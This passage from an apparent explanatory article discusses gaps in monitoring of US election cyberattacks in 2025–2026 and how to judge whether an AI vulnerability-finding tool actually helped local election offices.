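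Election day may also have looked quieter than it was because fewer people were watching. The EI-ISAC had tried to set up a national situation room for the November 2025 elections, to replace the one CISA no longer ran, but could not afford the software licences, The Spokesman-Review reported. An election security centre collected reports on election day in 2026, but it could pass on only what offices had noticed and chosen to share, and a thief who copies a voter list has good reason to avoid being noticed. The intelligence agencies finished their assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but its findings did not reach the press until September 2026. If a comparable review of the midterms takes as long, the public may not learn what it found until 2028.

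Better evidence would be a case in which Codex Security found a flaw, someone repaired it before the election, and the system's logs then recorded an attacker trying to exploit it. Comparing offices with and without Daybreak access would be less reliable, because well-staffed offices would probably have signed up first and would have been harder to hack anyway.
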